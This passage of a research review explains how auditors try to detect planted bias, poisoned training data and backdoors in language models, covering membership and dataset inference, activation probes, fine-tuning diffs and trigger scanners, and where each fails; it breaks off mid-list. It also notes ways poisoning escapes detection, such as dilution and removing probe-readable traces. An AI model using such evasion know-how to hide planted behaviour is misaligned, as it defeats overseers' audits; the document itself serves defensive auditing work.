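The test can give false positives when a dataset's examples are arranged in a meaningful order. It flagged 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, on models that could not have trained on them, probably because similar questions were next to each other. Oren and colleagues had to exclude those files.

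Planted comments mostly fail this requirement. Forty Citroen comments scattered over forty web pages have no order for a model to learn. A forum thread does have an order, but people reply to what came before, so any competent model would assign a higher probability to the real sequence than to a shuffled one, even one that never trained on the thread. News articles are usually separate documents in the training data, and sorting them by date creates the same problem as the thread. A poisoned fine-tuning dataset published as a single file looks more promising, but developers usually shuffle such examples before training, which destroys the published order.

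The method could work for a page that lists many reviews in random order, if several copies of the page reached the training data. The auditor would also need token probabilities, and should run the same test on an older model that can't have seen the page to check the order. A low p-value for the older model would mean that the order isn't random.

### Dataset inference

If the texts have no order, the auditor again has to compare them with other texts. Maini and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *LLM Dataset Inference*. The auditor collects the suspect texts and, from the same source, comparison texts that the model can't have trained on, then calculates many single-text scores for each, such as average loss, zlib and Min-K%. The auditor uses half of the texts to find the combination of scores that best separates the two sets, then applies it to the other half to test whether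 the suspect texts, on average, score more like training data than the comparison texts do. Without this split, the combination could fit chance differences between the samples and produce a false positive.

A low p-value here rules out chance, but not a difference in style. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) shows how much this matters, using tests on three sizes of OLMo 2. The model's developers had trained it on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but not on those of MMLU or the reading test DROP. For comparison texts, the researchers used each benchmark's own test questions, which seem like a natural match.

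Dataset inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at all three sizes. Three of the nine flags were correct, a precision of 33%. The researchers suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or construction, and that the method picked up this difference. If a published benchmark's training and test questions aren't similar enough, an auditor will struggle to find suitable comparison text for a propaganda campaign.

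The method also failed to detect a medical exam's training questions in any of seven medical models that had been trained on them. The same researchers later found that dataset inference flagged every commercial model family they tested on GSM8K except Google's Gemma 3, and inferred that Google probably hadn't trained Gemma 3 on those questions. The absence of a flag is fairly weak evidence, given the misses on the medical models.

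In another version, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, the auditor trains a language model on the suspect source and has it generate comparison passages in the same style, which the audited model can't have seen. Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with 2,000 passages per source. A classifier that never queried the audited model could tell the real passages from the generated ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and adding membership scores barely improved the classifier. The test was right in 12 of 32 cases, while always answering "not in the training data" would have been right in 16. With a generator trained on far more text, the real and generated passages became almost indistinguishable, and the number correct rose to 23. A batch of planted reviews is much too small to train a generator that good.

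Zarzecki and colleagues' experiments covered three methods and 25 models, and 201 of the 335 outcomes (60%) were correct. Each outcome is a judgment about a dataset, and the errors include both misses and false alarms, so 60% isn't the chance that a flagged dataset was in the training data.

The people running a campaign could apply dataset inference properly by withholding a random sample of their comments from publication. An outside auditor has no such sample. Articles that a propaganda site published after the model's training cutoff were certainly not in the training data, but they mention new people and events. Articles that web crawlers missed, from the same site and month as the ones being tested, may be a better choice. However, these could also differ from the articles that were collected, because crawlers tend to collect pages with more links, and some may be in the training data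 anyway because another site copied them.

### An audit that needs only the next word

Both of these methods need token probabilities, which most commercial chatbots don't provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a test that uses only the model's predicted next token. It relies on how much a few documents from a source help the model predict another document from the same source. If the model hasn't trained on the source, these examples should help. If it has, it already predicts much of the text correctly, so the examples help less and can even make its predictions worse.

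Suppose the auditor has a hundred comments like "We recommend Citroen for gravel". For each one, the audit works as follows:

1. Take extracts from the three other comments that share the most words with it.
2. Choose up to 16 positions where the next token, together with at least the one before it, also appears in those extracts. "Citroen" after "recommend" would be a typical choice.
3. Give the model the comment up to that position and record whether it predicts the right token.
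4. Repeat this with the extracts placed in front.
5. Count the positions where the extracts turned a wrong prediction into a right one (helped) and a right one into a wrong one (hurt).

The score for the batch is

contamination score = hurt / (helped + hurt)

so a high score suggests that the source was in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, which shows every position rather than just 16, the extracts helped 2 predictions and hurt 11 in a patent from the training data of Pythia-410M, a small open model. That gives a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they helped 10 and hurt 1, for a score of 0.09.

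Lau and colleagues tested 11 open base models whose training data is public, using 100 documents from most sources. This table compares results for whole datasets with those for single documents, and includes 95% intervals where the paper gives them for individual models.

| | Whole dataset | Single document |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, average of 11 models | 0.952 | 0.780 |
| AUC, GPT-Neo 125M | 0.977 (0.910–1.000) | 0.822 (0.807–0.838) |
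| AUC, OLMo 1B | 0.859 (0.538–1.000) | 0.696 (0.671–0.721) |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate, average | 89.3% | 17.3% |

The intervals are much wider for datasets because each model had only a few to test. For OLMo 1B, with six datasets from its training data, the true AUC could be close to chance.

Pooling helped much less here than the square-root formula predicts. If scores follow normal curves, an AUC of 0.780 for single documents means a separation of 1.1 standard deviations, and pooling a hundred independent documents should raise it to about 11. The dataset AUC of 0.952 corresponds to only 2.4. A correlation of about 0.2 between the scores of documents from one source would explain the gap, so these documents evidently share features that affect the score and don't average out.

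When the researchers set each model's threshold using only the other models, the audit detected 116 of the 129 datasets that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 9 of the 179 that were not. At these rates, about 67% of flags would be correct if one in ten of the sources an auditor tested were in the training data, but only about 15% would be correct if one in a hundred were.

The unseen datasets were mostly newer than the training data, so the date difference could explain some of this success. A classifier given only the texts had an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which they controlled what the models trained on.

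In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 sources, so whether a source was in the training data did not depend on its date or style. The AUC for whole datasets was 0.858, and recall at a 5% false positive rate was 68.0%. Zlib's AUC fell from 0.759 in the main experiment to 0.550, so its earlier success probably depended heavily on differences between the sources.

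In the other, they used a set of maths problems and a set of programming problems, which a text classifier could separate perfectly. When Pythia-410M had trained on both sets or on neither, the audit could hardly separate them (AUCs of 0.529 and 0.511). When the model had trained on only one set, the audit favoured that set with an AUC of about 0.95. This is good evidence that the score depends on exposure rather than style. However, the model was fine-tuned on the problems four times over, which is far more concentrated exposure than a few comments in a web crawl would get.

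For planted reviews, the main doubt is whether a high score means that the model trained on those reviews or only on similar text. The score measures how similar a batch is to what the model trained on, and the sources in the main experiment were large parts of the training data, such as all of Wikipedia. A model that had trained on a motoring forum might get a high score for Citroen comments that were never in its data. Zarzecki and colleagues found this problem in CoDeC, a related method that uses token probabilities. On Pythia models, CoDeC gave nearly the same score to the parts of a source that were in the training data and the parts that developers had held back. A model that had learned to prefer Citroen from other texts might also predict "Citroen" after "We recommend" without any help, and so appear to have trained on these comments.

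The audit can't yet give a clear answer on commercial models. It needs an interface that lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have removed this feature for newer models. Lau and colleagues tried the audit on five models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered as an assistant instead of continuing the document, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Opus got the highest possible score on one set of maths problems, but that score came from three changed predictions in a single document. The researchers don't treat the Claude results as evidence of contamination.

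DeepSeek and Kimi models did continue the text, but their scores didn't clearly separate training text from clean text either. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 (0.35–0.50) on Wikipedia pages it had very probably trained on, and 0.48 (0.40–0.56) on the clean comparison, Reddit posts from 2026. The researchers suggest that strong models already predict common text so well that adding the extracts changes too few predictions to measure.

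Ordinary fine-tuning had little effect on the signal in the open models, where the AUC for datasets mostly stayed within 0.02 of the base model's. But later training in step-by-step reasoning can weaken such signals.

### How many texts an audit needs

A negative result can mean that the source wasn't in the training data or that the audit was too small to notice. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how to tell these apart. Their analysis allows for the likely case that only a share α of the suspect texts reached the training data. If members score e standard deviations higher than non-members, the average of m texts moves by

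separation = α × e × √m

To detect this 80% of the time with a 5% false positive rate, the auditor needs about

m = (2.49 / (α × e))²

texts. Halving the share of members therefore quadruples the number of texts. With e at 0.66 as before, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Share of suspect texts in the training data | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 |
| 50% | 57 |
| 20% | 355 |
| 10% | 1,420 |
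| 4% | 8,870 |

The last row matches the earlier estimate for comments planted on pages that a crawler had already copied. Few campaigns against one car maker would give an auditor 8,870 independent comments to test. These numbers are also enough only if the auditor knows the average score of clean texts exactly. If the auditor has to estimate that average from the same number of comparison texts as suspect texts, the test needs twice as many of each.

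Combining the same scores in a better way wouldn't help much. Shihab and colleagues derive an upper limit on the recall of any test, based on how much the outputs for members and non-members overlap. For fifty comments that each have a 4% chance of being a member, and the same normal curves, the limit is 16% recall at a 5% false positive rate. To do better, an auditor would need a more informative score or more comments.

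In practice, the sample-size formula underestimated how many texts an audit needs. The researchers split collections of text at random, continued training small models on one half, and calculated how many texts an audit would need for 80% recall. In all nine usable cases, recall at the calculated size was lower, between 1% and 74%. The calculated size was typically about 60% of the size needed. The researchers suspect that the normal approximation fails in samples of a few dozen texts, but they haven't isolated the cause. Simulating the complete test on texts with known membership gave safer sizes.

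The wording of the planted text also matters. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues added reading-comprehension questions to the continued training of a model with 160 million weights, with four copies of each, and measured how much more familiar the questions became than in a clean run. Familiarity rose by 1.01 standard deviations with the exact text, 0.70 with a paraphrase, and 0.44 with the words shuffled. When the training data contained only the answers, the change was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is rough because the four versions contained different amounts of text. But it suggests that an audit with the original Citroen comments could still work if the developer had lightly reworded them, though it would need about twice as many texts, and would probably fail if the training data contained only the bare claim.

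All of this requires an estimate of e, which takes texts that the audited model is known to have trained on and matched texts that it hasn't. Outsiders generally have neither for a closed commercial model. They can still report what share of the batch the audit could have detected under a few plausible values of e, which is more informative than reporting "no evidence of contamination".

### Russian propaganda in a public web archive

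The best-known suspected campaign against language models is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish automatically in many languages. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for the network's articles. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of a monthly crawl of around 2 billion pages.

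These counts describe an archive, so the researchers also tested a model. They gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether any model had memorised Pravda content, and DFRLab acknowledge this. They tested older material instead:

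| Material | In Common Crawl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A 2023 press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Archived in readable form | Almost word for word |
| Phone numbers and addresses from announcements by Chinese PR firms | Archived | Reproduced |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
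| Pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Archived without their text | Not reproduced |

The Glassbridge failure occurred because the site's pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run. The archived copies that the researchers checked were therefore empty.

A model is very unlikely to guess a long, specific article from its first sentence, so when DFRLab got a model to reproduce one, the model had almost certainly trained on a copy of the text. The experiment can't show which copy, since press releases and popular news stories appear on many sites. It also gives little indication of how common such cases are, because DFRLab doesn't report how many articles it tried, how often attempts succeeded or how closely the output matched the original.

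The failures are harder to interpret. DFRLab conclude from the Doppelgänger result that a page in Common Crawl isn't necessarily in a model's training data. That is true, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because models usually can't reproduce a text they have trained on only once or twice. Meta may have filtered out those 10,000 pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising any.

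A comparison group would make the next audit much stronger. The Pravda site publishes a list of its pages, and Common Crawl has archived only some of them. Once a large open model with newer training data is available, an auditor could take 50 archived and 50 unarchived articles from the same weeks and use the same prompts and measure of overlap for both. If the model recited five archived articles and no unarchived ones, chance would produce such a result about 3% of the time. Also testing ordinary news articles with a similar number of archived copies would show whether the model memorised propaganda more than other news.

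None of this would show that the propaganda had influenced the model's answers. DFRLab write that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but they didn't measure the opinions in any model's responses. They also cite the 250-document result, which concerns backdoors rather than political claims.

Most of the public argument about the Pravda network concerns web search rather than training data. DFRLab lists NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, among the groups that have shown Russian propaganda reaching chatbots' answers through search results. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, doubt that chatbots are being groomed and attribute references to Kremlin-linked sites mainly to a shortage of better sources on some topics. Both accounts of what chatbots cite could be right, since a search for an obscure rumour may find little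 except the sites that spread it.

Neither finding would show that the propaganda is in a model's weights. If the false claims disappear when an auditor switches search off, the chatbot's developer can stop them by blocking the sites, without retraining the model.

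## Reading a bias from a model's internal activations

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for a bias in its activations, the numbers it computes before it produces a word. This could help when the bias barely shows in the model's answers. For example, a chatbot may call Citroen and Renault equally good even though planted training text has changed how it processes both names. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

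### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, about 2,000 numbers in a model with 1.4 billion weights. The auditor runs labelled texts through the model, picks a layer, and records the list h at the last token, since only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. A linear probe turns that list into a score between 0 and 1:

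score = σ(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model.

Suppose there were just two activations, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.4. A text with activations (1.2, 0.5) would have a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A text with activations (0.1, 0.9) would have a total of −1.1 and a score of 0.25.

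Probes are deliberately simple because a large classifier could infer a great deal about a text through its own computation. A weighted sum can only use differences that the model's activations already show along the direction defined by w.

A probe with 2,000 weights can almost always separate 200 training texts perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only its score on held-out texts, which it wasn't trained on, is informative. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking probes with control tasks, which use random labels. Braun (2026) requires a version of this check in *Excess Separability*, a method for detecting benchmark contamination. The auditor replaces the real labels with random ones and repeats the whole procedure. If the probe still beats chance on held-out texts, the procedure contains a mistake, usually in how the auditor split or rescaled the data.

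A control task with random labels doesn't reveal distribution shift. If all the comments labelled as training data came from a rally forum and all the others came from a forum for city drivers, a probe could separate them by topic alone and still pass the control task.

If the auditor trains the probe on some topics and tests it on others, with both labels present in each topic, a topic word such as "rally" is of little use in the test. But this doesn't remove a difference that is present in every topic, for example if all the non-members are newer.

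The auditor also needs labels, which seems impossible without the training data. The solution depends on the question:

| Question | Source of the labels | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on this text? | New texts, half of which the auditor trains a copy of the model on | A text |
| Does the model represent this claim as true? | Well-known true and false statements | A claim |
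| Has fine-tuning altered the model, and how? | None needed if the base model is available for comparison | A model |

### Probing for texts the model trained on

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced probes for this purpose in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*. They say that, as far as they know, nobody had used a language model's activations this way before. Their method has five steps:

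1. Collect texts that the model can't have trained on, either because they are newer than the model or because ChatGPT has just written them.
2. Label a random half as members and fine-tune a copy of the model on that half.
3. Run both halves through the copy and record the activations at one layer.
4. Train a linear probe to separate the two halves.
5. Run the suspect texts through the original model and score their activations with the same probe.

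Each text goes into a template that ends with a question about whether the statement is correct, and the probe uses the activations at the end of that question. Without a template, the AUC on one test set fell from 0.592 to 0.543.

This table compares the better of two versions of the probe, one trained on real texts and the other on ChatGPT-written texts, with the best of the scores based on token probabilities. The AUCs are for single texts. For the last two test sets, only ChatGPT-written texts were used.

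| Test set | Model | Are non-members newer? | Probe | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pythia 2.8B | Yes | 0.698 | 0.655 |
| WikiMIA | OPT 6.7B | Yes | 0.681 | 0.658 |
| ArxivMIA (paper abstracts) | TinyLLaMA 1.1B | Yes | 0.592 | 0.548 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA 13B | Yes | 0.603 | 0.559 |
| PubMedQA, included once | GPT-2 design, 1.4B | No | 0.540 | 0.530 |
| CommonsenseQA, included twice | GPT-2 design, 1.4B | No | 0.519 | 0.500 |

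The probe had the highest AUC every time, but its lead nearly disappeared at a strict threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, the version trained on real texts found 11.8% of members on average over the first four rows, compared with 10.4% for Min-K%.

The last two rows are the fairest test because their members and non-members came from the same benchmarks. With about 800 test texts of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.014, so the 0.540 could be a small real effect, but the 0.519 is indistinguishable from chance.

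Braun argues that the higher AUCs partly reflect the date difference. Liu and colleagues' probe couldn't learn that difference directly, because they trained it on random halves of the same collection. But they chose the layer and learning rate using part of each test set, where the dates did differ. A probe can also respond to unfamiliar names in newer texts without being trained to.

The probe also worked better when it was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on. For TinyLLaMA, a probe trained on Wikipedia texts had an AUC of 0.518 on paper abstracts, compared with 0.571 for a probe trained on abstracts. An auditor looking for planted comments about cars should therefore train the probe on newly collected comments about cars rather than on news articles.

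### Excess separability

Braun's method tests a whole set of texts at once and doesn't need a fine-tuned copy. The auditor trains a probe to separate the suspect texts from a reference set that the model hasn't trained on. If the two sets are otherwise interchangeable, the probe should succeed only if the model processes the suspect texts differently because it trained on them.

Real sets are rarely interchangeable, so Braun also trains a classifier on nuisance features, which capture differences between the texts that have nothing to do with what the audited model trained on:

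| Nuisance features | What they capture |
|---|---|
| Average of the token vectors before the first layer | Vocabulary |
| Frequencies of sequences of three to five characters | Wording, spelling and punctuation |
| Length, digits, punctuation, word length and variety of words | Format and style |
| Log-probability scores from an independent model | How predictable the text is |

Excess separability at a layer is the difference between two accuracies:

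excess = accuracy of the probe at that layer − accuracy of the nuisance classifier

The probe and the nuisance classifier are both scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of suspect texts and the share of reference texts labeled correctly. If the probe reaches 68% and the nuisance classifier 60%, the excess is 8 percentage points.

Braun found that this sensible idea doesn't work as a test. When he increased the number of nuisance features from 96 to 1,200 on simulated activations with no contamination, the false positive rate, which should have been 5%, rose from 3% to 99%. The number of texts stayed the same, so the extra features made the nuisance classifier less accurate, which made the excess look bigger.

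He therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Differences in vocabulary are already present in the token vectors before the first layer, while a trace of training should appear only after the model has processed the text. The final score is

T = Σ weight of layer × (probe accuracy at layer − placebo accuracy at layer)

The weights add up to zero, so subtracting the nuisance classifier's accuracy from every layer would make no difference. The auditor instead uses that classifier as a check, and must not draw any conclusion if it can separate the two sets well.

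The placebo shows how accuracy changes across layers when there is nothing to find. It comes from dividing reference texts into two groups that differ in their surface features about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. Since the model trained on neither group, any rise across layers must come from the texts themselves. These accuracies are fictional:

| | Before the first layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
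|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect against reference | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| Placebo | 60% | 63% | 65% |

With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the score is (68 − 65) − (60 − 60), or 3 points. To find out whether 3 points is unusual, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels, refits the probe and recalculates the score.

The auditor must also record the activations before the answer to a benchmark question appears, because a probe applied to later activations might detect whether the answer is plausible to the model. The same precaution makes sense for "We recommend Citroen for gravel", since activations recorded after "Citroen" could reflect a preference for the brand that came from other texts.

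Braun ran ten audits on real models, and none found contamination. Two used WikiMIA, where the nuisance classifier was about 86% accurate, so he gave no verdict on those. Four used text from the Pile, the public dataset that the Pythia models were trained on about once. The other four used a 1.4-billion-weight model from Oren and colleagues' contamination experiments. Its training data included one half of a random split of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, so the two halves were interchangeable.

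| Copies of PIQA | Text given to the probe | p-value | p-value with placebo uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |

The other rows cast doubt on the p-value of 0.0075. More copies should leave a stronger trace, but the result for 50 copies was weaker. Braun traced the problem to the placebo, which depends on a random split. Across eight splits, the placebo varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the scores from shuffled labels. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745.

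Training may still leave a trace in activations that these results missed. In simulations, the method usually detected a rise of one or two percentage points across layers, but its recall fell from 82.5% to 45% when the placebo groups came from a poorly chosen surface feature. Nobody knows how good the chosen feature is on real text. Still, Oren and colleagues' order test had detected every file included ten or more times. A probe that misses 50 copies of a benchmark seems unlikely to find forum comments that appeared once or twice.

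### Probing for a claim the model represents as true

An auditor trains a truth probe on statements known to be true or false, then uses it to score a suspect claim. The auditor has to know which claim to test, but doesn't need to find the planted text or know where the claim came from.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Believe It or Not* after planting false facts in models. For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 varied documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. One planted fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

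Researchers trained a truth probe on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to questions about the planted facts. They counted an item as a success for the planted fact only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Most of the planted facts met this criterion, but those that most blatantly contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, did not.

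The probe gave similar results when the researchers put the false fact in the system prompt and left the weights unchanged. Those models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it. A truth probe therefore measures how the model represents a claim in a particular context, so the empty prompt matters here too.

Slocum and colleagues then tried to separate planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The planted true facts were an important control because, without them, a probe could succeed by detecting the style of the synthetic documents.

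The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. These included three of the five false claims about events before the model's training data ended and all of those about later events, such as the claim that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Propagandists and advertisers are more likely to plant claims like these than false claims about the law of gravity.

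A model may treat a planted claim as true even when a probe can distinguish it from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied partly on features related to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, so the probe may have detected their style despite the control.

A practical audit would also score the claim in the base model, because the unaltered model may already favour the false version. In the researchers' tests, its answers often did so for recent events, since the real events had been surprising.

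It is less clear what a truth probe would reveal about a preference for Citroen. Slocum and colleagues studied only factual claims, and "Citroen is better" is an opinion, unlike "Citroen won this year's reliability survey." They also used 40,000 documents per fact, far more than most advertisers would get into a training set.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If the auditor has both models, there is a way to look for changes without guessing the claim. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a base model and its fine-tuned version. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer:

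δ = average of (fine-tuned activations − base activations)

δ often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the web texts were unrelated to that data. The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model output words related to it. A model trained on false cake-baking facts produced "Culinary". Second, they added a scaled-up version of δ to the activations while the model answered an unrelated request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

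The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, others on dangerous advice or a word-guessing game, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, described each model's fine-tuning, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant GPT-5 had found the broad subject.

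| Information available to GPT-5 | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Answers only, with 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

These are impressive results for finding out what an altered model was trained on. But GPT-5 was asked to describe the fine-tuning of models that had all been altered, so the results aren't detection rates for poisoning. The table doesn't show how often GPT-5 would describe an unpoisoned model as biased.

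The models had also trained on unusually uniform data. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. When the researchers added one web text for every ten documents about a false fact, the trace became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Two of the three models tested still absorbed the false facts fairly well as the mixture became more diverse, so a model can hold an implanted belief even when its activations show little trace of it.

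Poisoned fine-tuning data can be far more diluted than the mixtures Minder and colleagues tested. Their most diluted mixture had a ratio of 1 to 2, while ten examples promoting Citroen among 1,000 ordinary ones is a ratio of 1 to 100. If someone fine-tuned a model only on praise for Citroen, δ would probably produce words about cars, but there is little reason to expect that from ten examples in 1,000.

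### Where the outputs worked better

Sun and colleagues tested internal signals under these more diluted conditions in *Localize-and-Detect*. Each of their 108 poisoned models was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 to 50 poisoned examples for a single task. The auditor had to find that task among 141.

Their main method ranks tasks by how much fine-tuning changed the model's next-token probabilities. For comparison, they also ranked tasks by the change in two kinds of internal activation: the final layer's hidden states (its overall output) and the output of its attention component, which combines information from different tokens. For each task, they averaged the activations in both models and measured the angle between the averages. The numbers show how often the poisoned task was among the top three:

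| Signal | Compared with | Poisoned task in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Base model | 73 of 108 |
| Attention output | Base model | 29 of 108 |
| Hidden states | Base model | 25 of 108 |
| Attention output or hidden states | Base model and clean fine-tuned models | 108 of 108 |

The main method's larger number of prompts explains little of the gap. When limited to the 705 prompts used for the internal signals, it still ranked the poisoned task in the top three for 66 models.

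The perfect result in the last row requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, which an auditor who doesn't know the task is unlikely to have. The attention signal with clean references also seems to detect training on the task, whether or not the examples were poisoned. It ranked the task first for both models in each of three pairs, where one model was poisoned and the other was trained on the original responses to the same instructions.

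Better localisation wouldn't have improved the audit much. The second stage, which searches the answers for repeated content, detected the poison in only 64 of the 108 models even when the researchers gave it the correct task. The complete audit already succeeded on 56, so a perfect ranking could add at most eight more.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether individual answers containing the planted content produced unusual activations in the model. Across 9,720 answers, the AUC was 0.519, so the signal was almost useless for identifying the biased ones.

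The experiment doesn't rule out better internal methods. Sun and colleagues measured how much the activations changed on each task, while Minder and colleagues interpreted what the change represented. Someone could apply Minder and colleagues' approach to the poisoned models, although the dilution results suggest it would be difficult. For now, an auditor who has both models should start with their outputs, which are easier to collect and worked better here.

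### Moving a probe to another model

An auditor can't train a probe on one company's model and use it unchanged on another's, because the probe's weights apply to one model's activations. The 500th activation in Llama has no particular connection to the 500th in Qwen, and the two models may have different numbers of activations. The learned membership classifier that worked across several models avoided this problem by using token probabilities, which have the same meaning in all of them.

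A model and its fine-tuned copy are more alike, so Liu and colleagues could train a probe on the copy and apply it to the original. Their method still assumes that a few rounds of fine-tuning leave the same kind of trace as pre-training, during which the model may have processed the text once among billions of other texts. Braun points out that they didn't test this assumption.

The probe's performance depends on how the copy was fine-tuned. On WikiMIA, the probe's AUC for TinyLLaMA was 0.743 when the researchers updated all of the copy's weights and 0.627 when they used LoRA.

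### What can be decoded and what drives the answers

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could distinguish questions about Citroen from questions about Renault in almost any model, simply because the names differ. That would not show which car the model recommends.

To find out whether a direction affects the output, someone has to change it and see what happens. Minder and colleagues did this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

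new activations = h_fine-tuned + P(h_base − h_fine-tuned)

P keeps only the component along δ, so the replacement changes only that part of the fine-tuned activations. It made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that fine-tuning had biased them towards its subject even in unrelated text. The third became slightly worse on web text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on it.

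This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, though it concerns text prediction and not opinions. If adding a large multiple of δ produces text about cakes, that is weaker evidence, because activations may not shift that far in normal use.

To adapt the replacement experiment to a brand preference, an auditor could run the swapped-name test on the fine-tuned model, then repeat it with the suspected direction replaced. If the preference for Citroen fell towards the base model's level, and replacing other directions of similar importance had no such effect, the suspected direction probably helps produce the preference. The experiment wouldn't show which training texts caused the preference.

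The connection between a representation and an answer can also vary between questions. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text, so a single truth score can't describe both responses.

A biased model can also pass a probe. Braun notes that a developer can remove a linearly readable property from the activations without changing the model's behaviour much. He therefore recommends his method only for models whose developers aren't trying to hide anything, which excludes some of the models an auditor would most want to test.

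## Finding an unknown bias in a model's answers

An auditor often has no suspicious text to test and no idea what the bias is about. Asking a chatbot to compare Citroen and Renault, for example, only helps if the auditor already suspects a bias toward Citroen. Otherwise, the auditor has to work out what the model promotes and which requests trigger the bias.

### Why a scan for triggers doesn't help

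Most tools for finding poisoned models look for backdoors, and an auditor who recovers the trigger phrase has found the attack.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger phrase. It relies on two observations. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning data, so an auditor can sometimes get them to reproduce it. And when the trigger is in the prompt, the model's output probabilities and attention show distinctive patterns. A model that recommends Citroen to everybody doesn't show these patterns, because it has no trigger.

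Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner on 18 models with content planted in one writing task, such as poetry, but no trigger. It flagged none of them. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. The scanner worked on two of four models with real triggers, giving those two scores of 0.86 and 1.00.

The text that the scanner extracted contained fragments of the planted content for all 18 models, and for seven of them the content itself was among the top ten candidates. But about two-thirds of the strings extracted across the experiment were generic or described a task, and an auditor who doesn't know the subject would struggle to pick out the important ones.

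A model that writes freely may never mention the subject of its bias. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That text asked for the title of the fourth book, a question that wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

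### Finding the task that changed

*Localize-and-Detect* compares the fine-tuned model with its base model instead of searching for a trigger. Stage A looks for the kind of request where the two models differ most, and Stage B looks for what the fine-tuned model keeps adding to its answers.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on models with content planted in short verse, long narratives or lines of dialogue. The auditor has a list of 141 writing tasks with up to 30 prompts for each, and doesn't know which of them, if any, someone has poisoned. For each prompt, Stage A works as follows:

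1. The base model continues the prompt for up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most probable token.
2. Both models receive the prompt and this continuation.
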